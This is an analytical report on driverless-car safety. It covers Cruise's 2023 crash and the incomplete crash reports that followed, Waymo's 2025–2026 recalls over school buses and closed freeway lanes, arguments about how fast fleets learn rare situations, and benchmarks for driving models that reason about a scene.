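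Cruise planned to play the full video at those meetings and wait for questions. The employee presenting it had a poor internet connection, and the video froze or went blank. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging at the meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV. The DMV later said it had seen footage only up to the car's first stop. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably tried to play the full video, but the firm could not prove it.

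Cruise's staff understood how important the omission was. While preparing for NHTSA, the lawyer who later agreed about the "insane hypothetical" had called the car's movement the "biggest issue". In a message after the DMV meeting, which Luu also reproduces, she worried that "no regulator has really clued in". That afternoon, San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials watched the video without interruption, noticed the movement and asked about it. The regulators would probably have done the same if their connection had worked.

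Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. NHTSA's reporting order requires a description of events before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, and Cruise's deputy general counsel and communications director approved it. Before filing it, staff changed "launching" to "deflecting" in the description of how the Nissan had thrown the woman. The same paralegal wrote in the follow-up report, due within ten days of the crash, that there were no updates. Cruise first described the dragging in its 30-day report, after GM urged it to do so.

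Cruise's communications staff falsely told reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman. They were still saying this that afternoon, hours after senior members of the team had learned otherwise.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find enough evidence that anyone meant to mislead them. The best evidence against an intent to mislead is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video on the afternoon after the crash, about an hour before filing the report that left out the dragging.

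But Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators, and its clients were Cruise and GM. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the firm's report documents Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves out GM's. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. This admission makes the innocent explanation harder to accept for Cruise's written report, whatever happened in the meetings.

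### The end of the service

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It cited the danger of the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose the pullover, which the DMV had learned about from another agency. Two days later, Cruise paused driverless operation everywhere. Vogt resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

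The official penalties were small for a company of Cruise's size. Cruise offered the CPUC $75,000 to settle its case and eventually paid $112,500. It also paid NHTSA $1.5 million and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Koopman notes that the injured woman reportedly received between $8 million and $12 million. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, and Cruise never reopened its driverless service.

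### What the omission means for measuring the gap

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA within a day, so an analyst calculating crashes per mile would have counted it. But the report's narrative would have misled anyone studying the cause. It described a Cruise car that braked hard after another driver's car threw a pedestrian into its path, which sounds like a collision the Cruise car could do little about.

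A poor crash narrative affects one way of measuring the deployment gap much more than the other. An analyst who counts every crash may still get the field failure rate right, but has to know what went wrong in each crash to calculate the share of failures in untested situations. Suppose a fleet has 30 failures, 18 of them in situations missing from the tests. If the reports on six of those 18 leave out the unusual part, an outsider will count only 12 and put the untested share at 40 percent instead of 60.

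Such errors can happen without dishonesty. Contractors at the scene photographed blood on the road that showed how far the car had moved, and remote staff had watched part of the pullover. But Cruise did not interview those staff until 10 October, and the paralegal who wrote the reports relied on messages from colleagues and an internal database. Reports of strange failures are probably more prone to such errors than reports of ordinary ones, because a writer who doesn't know that something odd happened has no reason to ask about it.

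A separate state report might have provided a check, but Cruise decided that California's collision form, which includes a narrative, applied only to cars with a testing permit. This car had a deployment permit. California's 2026 rules close that loophole by requiring companies to send the state a copy of their federal crash report, though here the copy would have contained the same omission.

The dragging became public because people outside Cruise had seen evidence of it. Bystanders had posted video of the car's final position, city officials had watched the full recording, and on 6 October Forbes reported a local politician's account of it. If a similar failure had happened with no bystanders or emergency crew present, only the company might have known.

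On 16 October, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. It covered four incidents, two that Cruise had reported and two that had appeared only on social media. The two from social media may not have met the reporting threshold, but NHTSA considered them relevant to the same safety problem.

Regulators could rely less on companies' accounts of crashes by collecting the recordings. On 10 October, the DMV asked Cruise for video from nine cameras, starting 60 seconds before the contact and ending when police told remote staff to disable the car. If regulators had already required such video after every injury crash, they would have seen the dragging whether or not anyone at Cruise mentioned it.

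## What Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026 revealed

Waymo's recall filings are the most detailed public record of rare failures in a large driverless fleet. Waymo writes them itself, as Cruise did its crash reports, but they can describe dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone.

Waymo filed six recalls between May 2025 and November 2026:

| Filed | Problem | Systems recalled | State of the fix when Waymo filed |
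|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Collisions with gates and chains | 1,212 | In newer software, from November 2024 |
| December 2025 | Driving on too early at stopped school buses | 3,067 | Installed |
| May 2026 | Entering floodwater on faster roads | 3,791 | Temporary limits on driving |
| June 2026 | Entering closed freeway work zones | 3,871 | In development |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Freeway driving switched off |
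| November 2026 | Moving off while police direct traffic | 4,488 | Apparently installed |

The earliest total comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), and the two for November come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The totals mainly reflect fleet size. Waymo's driverless cars share their software, so the company recalls nearly all of them each time, even if the problem has appeared in only a few. The June 2026 recall, for example, covered 3,871 systems after cars entered closed work zones 13 times.

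### A rule about blocking buses

Drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the lights are off and the arm is back in. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove past it too early.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why Waymo cars waiting for school buses sometimes drove on. Waymo designs its cars not to block priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses, so a car that is in the way should move. This feature had not caused the problem until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

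A change in prediction can reverse a decision even if the rules stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software assigns a penalty of 20 for blocking a priority vehicle and 10 for leaving a stopped school bus too early. The car then stays as long as it puts the probability that it is blocking a priority vehicle below 50 percent, the point at which the expected penalty for staying (20 × 0.5) equals the penalty for leaving. An update that raises this estimate from 10 to 60 percent beside a typical school bus would make the car leave instead of wait. Waymo's software may weigh such choices differently. In this example, though, an engineer who reviewed only the rules would find no change, and the new predictions might even be more accurate on average.

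Waymo's fix changed the car's priorities so that it no longer puts getting out of the way ahead of staying stopped for a school bus. This is more robust than adjusting the predictions because it works for any value of *q*, but the car still has to recognise that the bus's signals are on.

Waymo had almost certainly tested its cars around school buses, since it had written a feature that refers to them. But a simulation could have exposed this fault only if it ran the new prediction software together with the planner and continued after the car had stopped. A test that ended when the car stopped would have recorded a pass. The Cruise car also dragged the pedestrian after the point where a simple test would have ended.

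Road testing might easily have missed the defect too. Waymo knows of 12 traffic citations related to it. The company's cars were driving about two million miles a week, or roughly 18 million miles between mid-September, when the release was widely deployed, and mid-November, when the fix was complete. At that rate of one citation per 1.5 million miles, a million miles of testing would have had about an even chance of producing none. The defect may have been even harder to find if the August release was tested during the school holidays, when cars would have met few school buses.

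This case supports the strict view in *Safety Case Templates* that test miles count as evidence only for the software version that drove them. Waymo's earlier miles were good evidence that the blocking feature was harmless, until an update to a different part of the software made the feature dangerous.

### From the first event to the recall

Most of these dates come from Waymo's filing:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
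|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on |
| 25 September | Police or school officials issue the first of the 12 citations |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee approves an urgent update |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the update on every affected car |
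| 14 November | The last of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |

Waymo's monitoring detected the event of 22 September, about a week after the wide deployment, but the company only later identified it as the first known case of the defect. In October, Waymo's engineers analysed a rise in the rate at which its cars were passing school buses and found the cause.

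A Waymo also passed a school bus in Atlanta on 22 September, and a media report of the incident prompted NHTSA's investigation. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street on the right of the bus and stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to students who were getting off. This may be the event in Waymo's filing, although Waymo says the car slowed and NHTSA says it stopped.

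NHTSA had only one report at that point, but it considered earlier incidents very likely because the fleet drove so many miles each week. The inference was sound, as the citations had already begun. The investigation opened 13 days before Waymo's committee approved the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the investigation sped up the fix.

The number of incidents differs by source. Waymo's 12 citations include only those it linked to this defect. In a letter described by The Robot Report, the Austin school district reported 19 illegal passes, including one while a student was still in the road. The district said five of them came after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem, though some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more. Austin's count may be high partly because at least some of its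 buses have cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arm. A district without such cameras would probably notice fewer violations.

### Violations after the fix

On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the update, an empty Waymo in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

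The update had apparently worked, because the car stopped and stayed there until a remote agent wrongly answered "no". NHTSA had already asked how Waymo's software and remote staff decide whether a car may pass a stopped school bus, in the first question of its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December. The NTSB's findings are preliminary and don't explain why the agent gave that answer.

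Waymo could require the car to stay stopped whenever its software detects active signals, whatever the agent says. But the software will sometimes be wrong, and a car that agents couldn't override could then block the road behind a parked bus. The better choice depends on how often the software and the agents each make mistakes, which Waymo can measure from its logs.

According to the recall filing, Waymo's engineers found the defect while analysing "increased rates" of school bus passes. This implies that the cars were already passing some buses before the August release. Removing the defect would only return the rate to that earlier level, which may help explain why violations continued.

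On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the update was an adequate fix and what had caused the later violations. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The update could still have prevented most of the violations that would otherwise have happened.

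Suppose NHTSA identified 20 incidents before the fix and 30 after it. The first 20 happened over about 18 million miles, which is 1.1 per million. The rate after the fix depends on how long the other 30 took to accumulate:

| When the 30 later incidents happened | Miles in school weeks | Rate per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of March 2026 | 48 million | 0.63 | 44% |
| Over the year to November 2026 | 140 million | 0.21 | 81% |

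The incident counts are invented, and the mileages are rough estimates based on the fleet's growth from two million miles a week to more than four million. In both cases, 60 percent of the incidents came after the fix, even though the rate fell. NHTSA keeps the real totals confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The best denominator for the incident rate would be the number of stopped school buses the cars had met, which NHTSA requested in its December letter.

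Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging because the period includes parts of two school years, but it also includes the summer holidays.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had been offering the public freeway rides for five months when one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into a planned work zone in Phoenix. More entries followed, in two groups separated by a recall:

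| Date in 2026 | Entries | What the cars did | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Passed ramp closure signs in Phoenix | See next row |
| 19 April | 5 | The same | Limited freeway driving until it had better information about closures |
| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area | Limited freeway driving again, then updated the software |
| 1 October–6 November | 8 | Entered closed lanes | Another update on 6 November |
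| 9 November | 3 | Entered lanes closed off with cones | Stopped driverless freeway rides after California's ban |

In its June recall filing with NHTSA, Waymo attributed the defect to the cars sometimes failing to recognise the work zone and sometimes giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Software that gives too much priority to avoiding braking traffic can select an empty lane behind a row of cones as the safest place on the road.

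No single update introduced this defect. The recall covers systems going back to March 2022, so Waymo apparently thinks it had existed for more than four years. In the formula for the failure rate, *p* was already high, but *r* was close to zero while the driverless cars stayed off freeways. Safety drivers testing on freeways in those years could have steered away from a closure before the car entered it.

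Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall on 8 June. The update improved the cars' recognition of work zones, gave these zones higher priority relative to other hazards and made the cars slow down when they might be inside a work zone. Waymo began installing the update on 16 June, began returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

Waymo's cars had 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, so the June update did not solve the problem. The rate per mile may still have fallen, because the fleet had grown and Waymo had limited its freeway driving for part of the spring. Outsiders can't tell how much the update helped without knowing the number of freeway miles in each period.

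### The traffic break and California's ban

On 6 November, the day of the second update, a Waymo tried to pass the patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it, according to Rivers.

A traffic break has no cones or closure signs. The June update improved the car's response to emergency vehicles, but Waymo described this improvement in its filing as applying when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. If the software worked as described, the improvement may not have been active on Interstate 280.

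The update of 6 November was supposed to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to Waymo's recall filing, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars entered closed lanes.

California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order applies to Waymo's permits for both public service and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026) and will stay in force until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). After the order became public on 17 November, Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

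Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. The one for closed lanes, numbered 26E086, covers both the fifth and sixth generations of its system, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth, so the newer generation evidently has the problem too. For now, the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

The other recall concerns intersections where police direct traffic by hand. Waymo's cars stopped for an officer's signal but did not always stay stopped. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, points out that police sometimes need drivers to ignore the usual rules. Software that treats a green light as permission to go has to recognise that an officer's raised hand overrides the light, even if the officer then turns away or briefly lowers the hand. Waymo had fixed one of the two November problems before filing, apparently this one.

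### Sensible rules in conflict

Several of these failures happened because the cars followed a sound driving rule, such as not blocking a bus or steering away from hazards ahead, when it conflicted with a more important one.

Engineers can test each rule separately, but the number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of rules. Software with 50 rules has 1,225 pairs that might conflict, and a new rule adds 50 more. Most pairs will never matter, and engineers can settle some conflicts in advance by ranking the rules, as Waymo did for school buses. But under a strict ranking, a car that must never enter a coned-off lane could stay in the path of a skidding lorry even when the closed lane is empty and is the only way out.

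Learned software makes conflicts harder to find, because its priorities may not exist as a readable list. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman asks whether a move to end-to-end machine learning, in which a network learns the whole task from sensor data to driving, has made Waymo's fixes harder to get right. The filings don't settle this, but they describe the school bus failure in terms of separate features for prediction and priority, which suggests that at least some of the older structure remained.

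### One mistake, many cars

The 13 spring entries happened on only three days, probably because the cars run the same software and can all misread the same closure. This clustering makes any estimate of the failure rate less certain. If the 13 entries were independent, the 95 percent interval for their expected number would be about 7 to 22, with the upper end about three times the lower. If each day counts as one observation, the interval for the expected number of such days is 0.6 to 8.8, with the upper end about 14 times the lower. The true uncertainty is probably somewhere in between, since Waymo didn't state in its filing whether the cars on each day entered the same closure.

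Because the entries cluster, the operator also has a chance to prevent most of them. If Waymo had recognised the first entry on 18 May immediately and kept its other cars away from the area, there might have been one or two that day instead of seven. But a car that doesn't recognise a work zone can't report that it has entered one. Someone else, such as a passenger, a road worker or a remote employee, has to notice, and then the company has to warn the rest of the fleet within minutes.

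Waymo's committee began reviewing the Phoenix entries on 20 April, nine days after the first and one day after the other five. Koopman argues that a company that put safety first would have started a rapid review on 11 April, without waiting for more incidents. He acknowledges that the recall filing doesn't show whether Waymo did so. A car driving past closure signs into a work zone is serious enough to justify halting service, at least on the freeways near planned closures, although halting it after every odd event would be excessive for a fleet that meets hundreds a week.

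### Fixes that miss the next variant

Koopman wrote in June 2026 that Waymo had kept operating after three quick fixes, for school buses, floods and work zones, and that more incidents had followed each time. He concluded that temporary restrictions are hard to get right because a company can't track every hazard in real time.

Later events support him. Better information about planned closures could help prevent entries like those in Phoenix, where the cars drove past ramp signs. It would help less when the information is incomplete or out of date and the car has to work out from the cones which lanes are closed, as in the Bay Area. The June software update addressed cones, but closed lanes were still a problem in October. The school bus update addressed the conflict over blocking, but in January a car passed a bus because of human error.

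Each fix seems to have been a reasonable response to the failure that prompted it, but deciding how widely to apply the lesson is difficult. After the Phoenix entries, Waymo could have defined the problem as missed ramp signs, closed freeway lanes in general, or any road where temporary instructions override the usual ones. The broadest definition would have included the traffic break and the police hand signals, but a fix would have taken much longer to test, and Waymo would have had to keep its cars off many more roads in the meantime.

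Koopman's sample is also biased towards failure, because a quick fix that works rarely makes the news. Waymo may have made dozens of successful fixes. Koopman sees this possibility as a reason for criticism and asks how many other problems Waymo has fixed quietly without a recall. Both readings fit the public record, since companies don't publish the changes they make between recalls.

He also notes that all three recalls followed prominent news stories, though he acknowledges that this doesn't prove the stories caused them. In the school bus case, Waymo approved the update more than a month before the Safety Board decided on a recall. The publicity may have influenced Waymo's decision to call the problem a defect more than its decision to fix it.

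Updates that combine several changes can also make it harder to learn which one worked. The November 2025 update included the fix for the defect and other improvements to behaviour around school buses. Combining them probably made the cars safer sooner, but a later fall in violations would not by itself show which change was responsible.

### Waymo's case

Waymo has a strong defence on several points. It reported no collisions from the school bus defect or the 11 closed-lane incidents in autumn. The 13 spring entries caused no collisions or injuries, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. The company's monitoring caught the first known school bus event without a citation or complaint, and its engineers then updated more than 3,000 cars in 12 days. A recall that requires a workshop visit can take years, and some owners never bring their cars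 in.

Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. In the January incident in Austin, five other vehicles passed the same school bus, four of them before the Waymo's remote agent had answered. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often people illegally pass school buses before deciding on the recall, but the filing doesn't give the figures. If Waymo's cars passed buses illegally less often than people do, publishing the comparison would help its case. It would not excuse the behaviour, because Waymo can fix a defect in every car at once, which is much easier than changing the habits of millions of drivers.

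Waymo also notes that its cars' sensors were still working as the cars passed the buses, and could have detected a child in the road. This lowers the risk, but a car stopped for a bus is safer than one that has to brake when a child appears. In a freeway work zone, speeds are higher and workers may step out from behind a truck.

Waymo reported 24 incidents in closed freeway lanes or work zones across spring and autumn, and the absence of collisions in them is weak evidence of safety. If the incidents were independent, this record would be compatible with a collision risk as high as 12 percent per incident, and clustering makes the evidence weaker still. If the real risk were 1 percent, there would be a 79 percent chance of seeing no collision in 24 incidents. But at the pace of those two periods, about 110 incidents a year, the fleet would still have roughly one collision a year, possibly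 with a road worker.

The DMV was therefore right not to wait for a crash. The ban has a drawback, because some passengers will use human-driven cars on the freeway instead. Waymo's 95 percent reduction in serious crashes can't show how large that drawback is, since the human benchmark excludes freeways.

### How to show that a fix works

Waymo began returning to freeways nine days after it started installing the June update, too soon for its driverless cars to have gathered much evidence on the road. In spring, they had entered closed work zones on three days out of 38, or about one day in 13. By the rule of three, Waymo would need more than a year without such an entry, at the same amount of freeway driving, to show with 95 percent confidence that these days had become ten times rarer. The decision to return must therefore have rested mainly on simulation, closed-course tests and supervised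 driving.

The California ban also prevents Waymo from collecting driverless freeway miles in the state. But test cars with safety drivers can gather useful evidence much faster if their staff seek out roadworks instead of waiting to come across them. To show that its software would enter fewer than one in 1,000 closures, Waymo would need to handle about 3,000 in a row without a mistake, counting each takeover that prevented an entry as a failure. A few dozen cars visiting several closures a night could do this in about a month. The closures would have to include varied layouts, police vehicles and missing cones, because 3,000 passes of similar roadworks would be weak evidence of how the software would handle an unusual one.

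## Whether the gap closes as miles accumulate

After a failure on the road, a company can look for the cause and update its whole fleet. If it fixes failures faster than its cars encounter new ones, the deployment gap will shrink as the miles add up. Engineers disagree about how quickly this happens. Some expect more driving to close most of the gap, while others expect each improvement to need far more data than the last. A third group hopes that software able to reason about a scene will handle situations it has never encountered.

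### The repair loop

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company uses driving mistakes to improve its software. A program called the Critic searches driving logs for poor driving. Waymo generates better alternatives, trains the driving software on them and tests the new version in its Simulator, where the Critic checks the result. The company releases the update once it judges that no unreasonable risk remains. Waymo's account explains how this process should work but gives little detail on how it can fail. Jones's *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (2025) reports that Waymo published it to build trust after its cars were involved in deadly incidents with pets.

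Suppose a car drives between two cones into a closed freeway lane. Something has to flag the event first, but the Critic may miss it for the same reason the car did, because Waymo builds the driving software, the Simulator and the Critic from one underlying model. If the Critic missed 1 percent of mistakes at random, it would soon catch each kind when another car repeated it. But if it shares the car's blind spot for an unusual row of cones, it could miss that mistake every time. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) acknowledges the risk of the software "grading its own homework". Waymo also uses feedback from riders and local communities, which is valuable because people make different mistakes from the software.

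Staff then have to triage the many odd events that a large fleet produces each week. An empty car that entered a closed lane and hit nothing may look unimportant. Staff also have to decide how broadly to define the problem, which proved difficult in Waymo's 2026 recalls.

Engineers then rebuild the event in simulation and vary it, for example by moving the cones or adding traffic. If glare on the cones confused the car and the simulator doesn't reproduce glare, the simulated car will behave correctly and the engineers may look for the cause in the wrong place. If they vary only the traffic, they may produce a fix that works for just one arrangement of cones.

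The fix can cause new problems, because retraining a network to handle cones also changes how it handles other things. Engineers rerun old test cases to catch these problems, but the tests reveal them only if they cover the behaviour that broke. According to Waymo (2025), its steering committee and Safety Board check before release that the remaining risk is in line with targets set in advance. For a rare event, that check has to rely heavily on simulation.

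If each of the seven steps (flagging, triage, rebuilding, variation, repair, retesting and release) worked 90 percent of the time, the loop would fix a failure only 48 percent of the time. The company can try again when the failure recurs, but each recurrence is another dangerous event on a public road.

### More miles

The best evidence that the loop works is that Waymo's crash rate has stayed low while its fleet has grown. After 170 million miles, its cars had been in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, and the cumulative figure was the same after 271 million miles. If Waymo calculated the human benchmark the same way both times, the reduction over the latest 101 million miles was between about 80 and 84 percent. If the fleet had been growing faster than Waymo could fix its software, the crash rate would probably have been higher.

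But we can't tell from a steady crash rate whether the cars are getting better at handling rare situations. Many of the remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions that Waymo's software can do little to prevent, so the total could look much the same either way. A more useful figure would be how often the cars fail in a way Waymo has not seen before in each period, which Waymo could estimate from its logs.

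Waymo also argues that it learns things from driverless miles that it can't learn from any other testing. In its view, simulation and supervised driving can hide situations that appear only when the software is solely responsible. This is plausible, since a safety driver who takes over early prevents the company from seeing what would have happened next. If Waymo is right, companies can't close the whole gap before release, because some of the evidence they need comes only from driverless service.

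### Why learning slows in the tail

Under the power-law model, a fleet has to drive many times further for each reduction in unseen situations. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue that learning from those situations takes longer still. They wrote the analysis for Mobileye, which sells driving systems, and a companion post promotes the company's remedy.

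The argument starts with the ambiguity of ordinary driving. A driver approaching a slow car may reasonably change lanes or stay behind it, but a recording shows only one choice. A network trained on many such recordings adjusts its settings one way when a driver changes lanes and back again when another driver stays behind. These adjustments cancel out on average but leave random noise, which can drown out what the network learns from rare events.

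Let *p* be the share of training examples that show a particular rare situation, *T* the number of examples the network has trained on and *d* the number of dimensions in its input. The useful adjustments all point the same way, so they add up to about *pT*. The noise behaves like a random walk and grows only as √(*T*/*d*). Dividing the first by the second gives:

signal-to-noise ratio ≈ *p* × √(*Td*)

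The network learns the situation reliably once this ratio reaches about 1, which takes roughly 1/(*dp*²) examples. If *d* is 10,000 and the situation makes up one example in a million, the network needs about 100 million examples, 100 of which show the situation. If the situation is ten times rarer, the network needs ten billion examples, 1,000 of which show it. The rarer situation therefore has to appear more times before the network learns it.

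For the tail as a whole, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume a power law with exponent *a*, as in the earlier estimate of unseen situations. The error then falls as *T*^(−(*a* − 1)/(2*a*)). This exponent is exactly half the one for the unseen share, so a given reduction requires the square of the increase in data:

| Exponent *a* | Increase in miles to cut the unseen share tenfold | Increase in data to cut the learning error tenfold |
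|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 2 | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 1.5 | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
| 1.25 | 100,000-fold | 10-billion-fold |

They favour the bottom row because it matches the slow improvement they attribute to language models under the "Chinchilla law". With that row's exponent of 0.1, cutting error a hundredfold would take 10²⁰ times as much data. But DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study fitted an exponent of about 0.28 for data, and applied it only to the part of the error that more data can remove. With 0.28, the same cut would take about 14 million times as much data. That is still impractical, but the amount of data needed depends heavily on the exponent, which nobody has measured for driving safety.

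The analysis also uses an invented learning problem. Nine-tenths of the examples are of one common type, which has two equally good answers. The correct answer for each rare example can be chosen at random, so learning one doesn't help the network with the next. Driving isn't like that, since training on one city's work zones helped Ghosh and colleagues' planner in most of the other cities. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that larger networks would do even worse than their simple one. Their mechanism is probably real, but the table is more useful as a warning about collecting data indiscriminately than as a forecast.

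### Mobileye's remedy

In the companion post, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, propose finding failures separately from fixing them. They give the example of a motorcyclist who has fallen in the road. Software could get this wrong every time and still have a good average, because the situation almost never occurs. They would therefore train the software to improve on its worst kind of situation:

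minimise over the software's settings: the largest, over all situations *s*, of the average error on variations of *s*

Taking the average within each situation prevents one mislabelled image from dominating the training. Mobileye's tool, Meteor, searches for the worst situations. It analyzes a failure and generates a possible explanation in words, for example that the software fails to detect people whose legs or head are hidden. It then retrieves similar scenes from Mobileye's recordings, or generates new ones, and tests whether the software performs unusually badly on them. If so, the scenes become training data.

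According to their formula, raising a situation's share of the training data this way from one in a million to one in a thousand would cut the number of examples needed by a factor of a million. One of Meteor's sample searches, for feet hidden by the hood of a car, closely resembles what the Cruise car had to interpret from its sensors in October 2023. But the post gives no measurements of how much Meteor has improved Mobileye's driving. The tool also starts from failures in data the company already has, so it helps less with situations that are missing from the recordings and that nobody has thought to describe.

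### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work for five years, expects steady but slow progress. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), he told Patel that reliability is "a march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has the first nine, and going from there to 99 percent takes about as much work as going from 99 to 99.9. He thought his team at Tesla had gained two or three nines in five years. He also remembered a perfect ride in a Waymo in about 2014, long before the company could offer such rides to the public at scale.

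This rule of thumb is more optimistic than it sounds, because if every nine takes the same amount of work, failures fall exponentially with effort. Under a power law with *a* = 2, each nine takes 100 times as many miles. Both can be true only if the fleet, the simulators and the other tools grow fast enough to supply 100 times as much experience for the same work. Waymo's rider-only miles grew about 270-fold between its first million and June 2026. With *a* = 2, that would cut unseen situations per mile about 16-fold, or slightly more than one nine. Under Mobileye's formula, the learning error would fall only fourfold if those miles were the sole source of data.

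The number of nines also depends on what counts as a failure. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, about 99.9997 percent of five-mile trips pass without one, which is already five nines. Waymo's record at closed freeway lanes is evidently much worse. Karpathy's rule describes how progress feels to an engineer, and we can't use it to work out how many more nines a particular hazard needs.

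### Models that reason about a scene

Many recent driving models generate a short description of the scene and the planned maneuver before they produce a path. For example, a model might output "The right side of the lane is closed, so I will slow down and steer left." Engineers build these models on vision-language models, which are trained on large collections of images and text. Such a model may therefore interpret an officer's raised hand correctly even if its driving logs contained no example of one.

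Three papers present public benchmarks that test how well this works in unusual situations: *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) and *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

| | WOD-E2E | KITScenes LongTail | nuReasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 4,021 clips | 1,000 scenarios | 20,000 clips |
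| Source | Waymo's driving logs | Two years of purpose-made recordings | Logs from Motional, a driverless car company |
| Scale | 4 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
| What earns a high score | Matching a path that human raters scored highly | Driving like an expert and following instructions | Avoiding collisions, staying on the road and driving like the recorded driver |
| Best score reported | 8.135 | 5.06 | 73.09 |

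All three give the model a recorded moment and score the path it proposes for the next few seconds. The model never drives that path, so the tests can't show whether it would recover from a small error or how other drivers would react.

For WOD-E2E, Xu and colleagues looked for situations that make up less than 0.03 percent of driving. They used handwritten rules and a language model to select 6,888 miles from one batch of 6.4 million, and human reviewers kept about 30 percent of the selection. The clips include construction zones, animals, debris and cyclists losing control. For each scored clip, raters chose the moment when the car had to react and scored three possible paths from 0 to 10. They took off two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency.

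A model receives the score of the rated path it follows most closely. At speeds above about 25 miles per hour, full credit requires being within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise of that path after three seconds. The score falls quickly outside that area but never below 4. In one example, a model received a 4 despite turning right where all the rated paths turned left. An average can therefore hide serious mistakes. A model that scored 9 for sensible paths and 4 for the rest would average 8.135 while failing on about one clip in six.

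In the 2025 results, three models that wrote out their reasoning scored 7.556, 7.736 and 7.986. Three that did not scored 7.543, 7.717 and 7.779, so reasoning alone did not guarantee a better result. *DriveMA* (2026) later reached 8.079, and *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning* (Seo and Joa, 2026) raised the published record to 8.135. *DriveMA* used the benchmark's score as the reward in its final training, on 479 rated samples, as the 7.986 model had done. This is a reasonable way to teach a model what the raters prefer, but some of the gain may come from learning how the score works. The models also trained on clips from the same categories as the test, so the benchmark measures performance in rare situations more than in new ones.

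KITScenes LongTail (Wagner et al.) used software to compare the steering and acceleration described in each model's reasoning with the path the model produced. Depending on the model, all the stated actions matched in only 3 to 50 percent of scenarios. This standard is strict, because one mismatch out of four counts as a failure, but even individual actions matched only 50 to 77 percent of the time.

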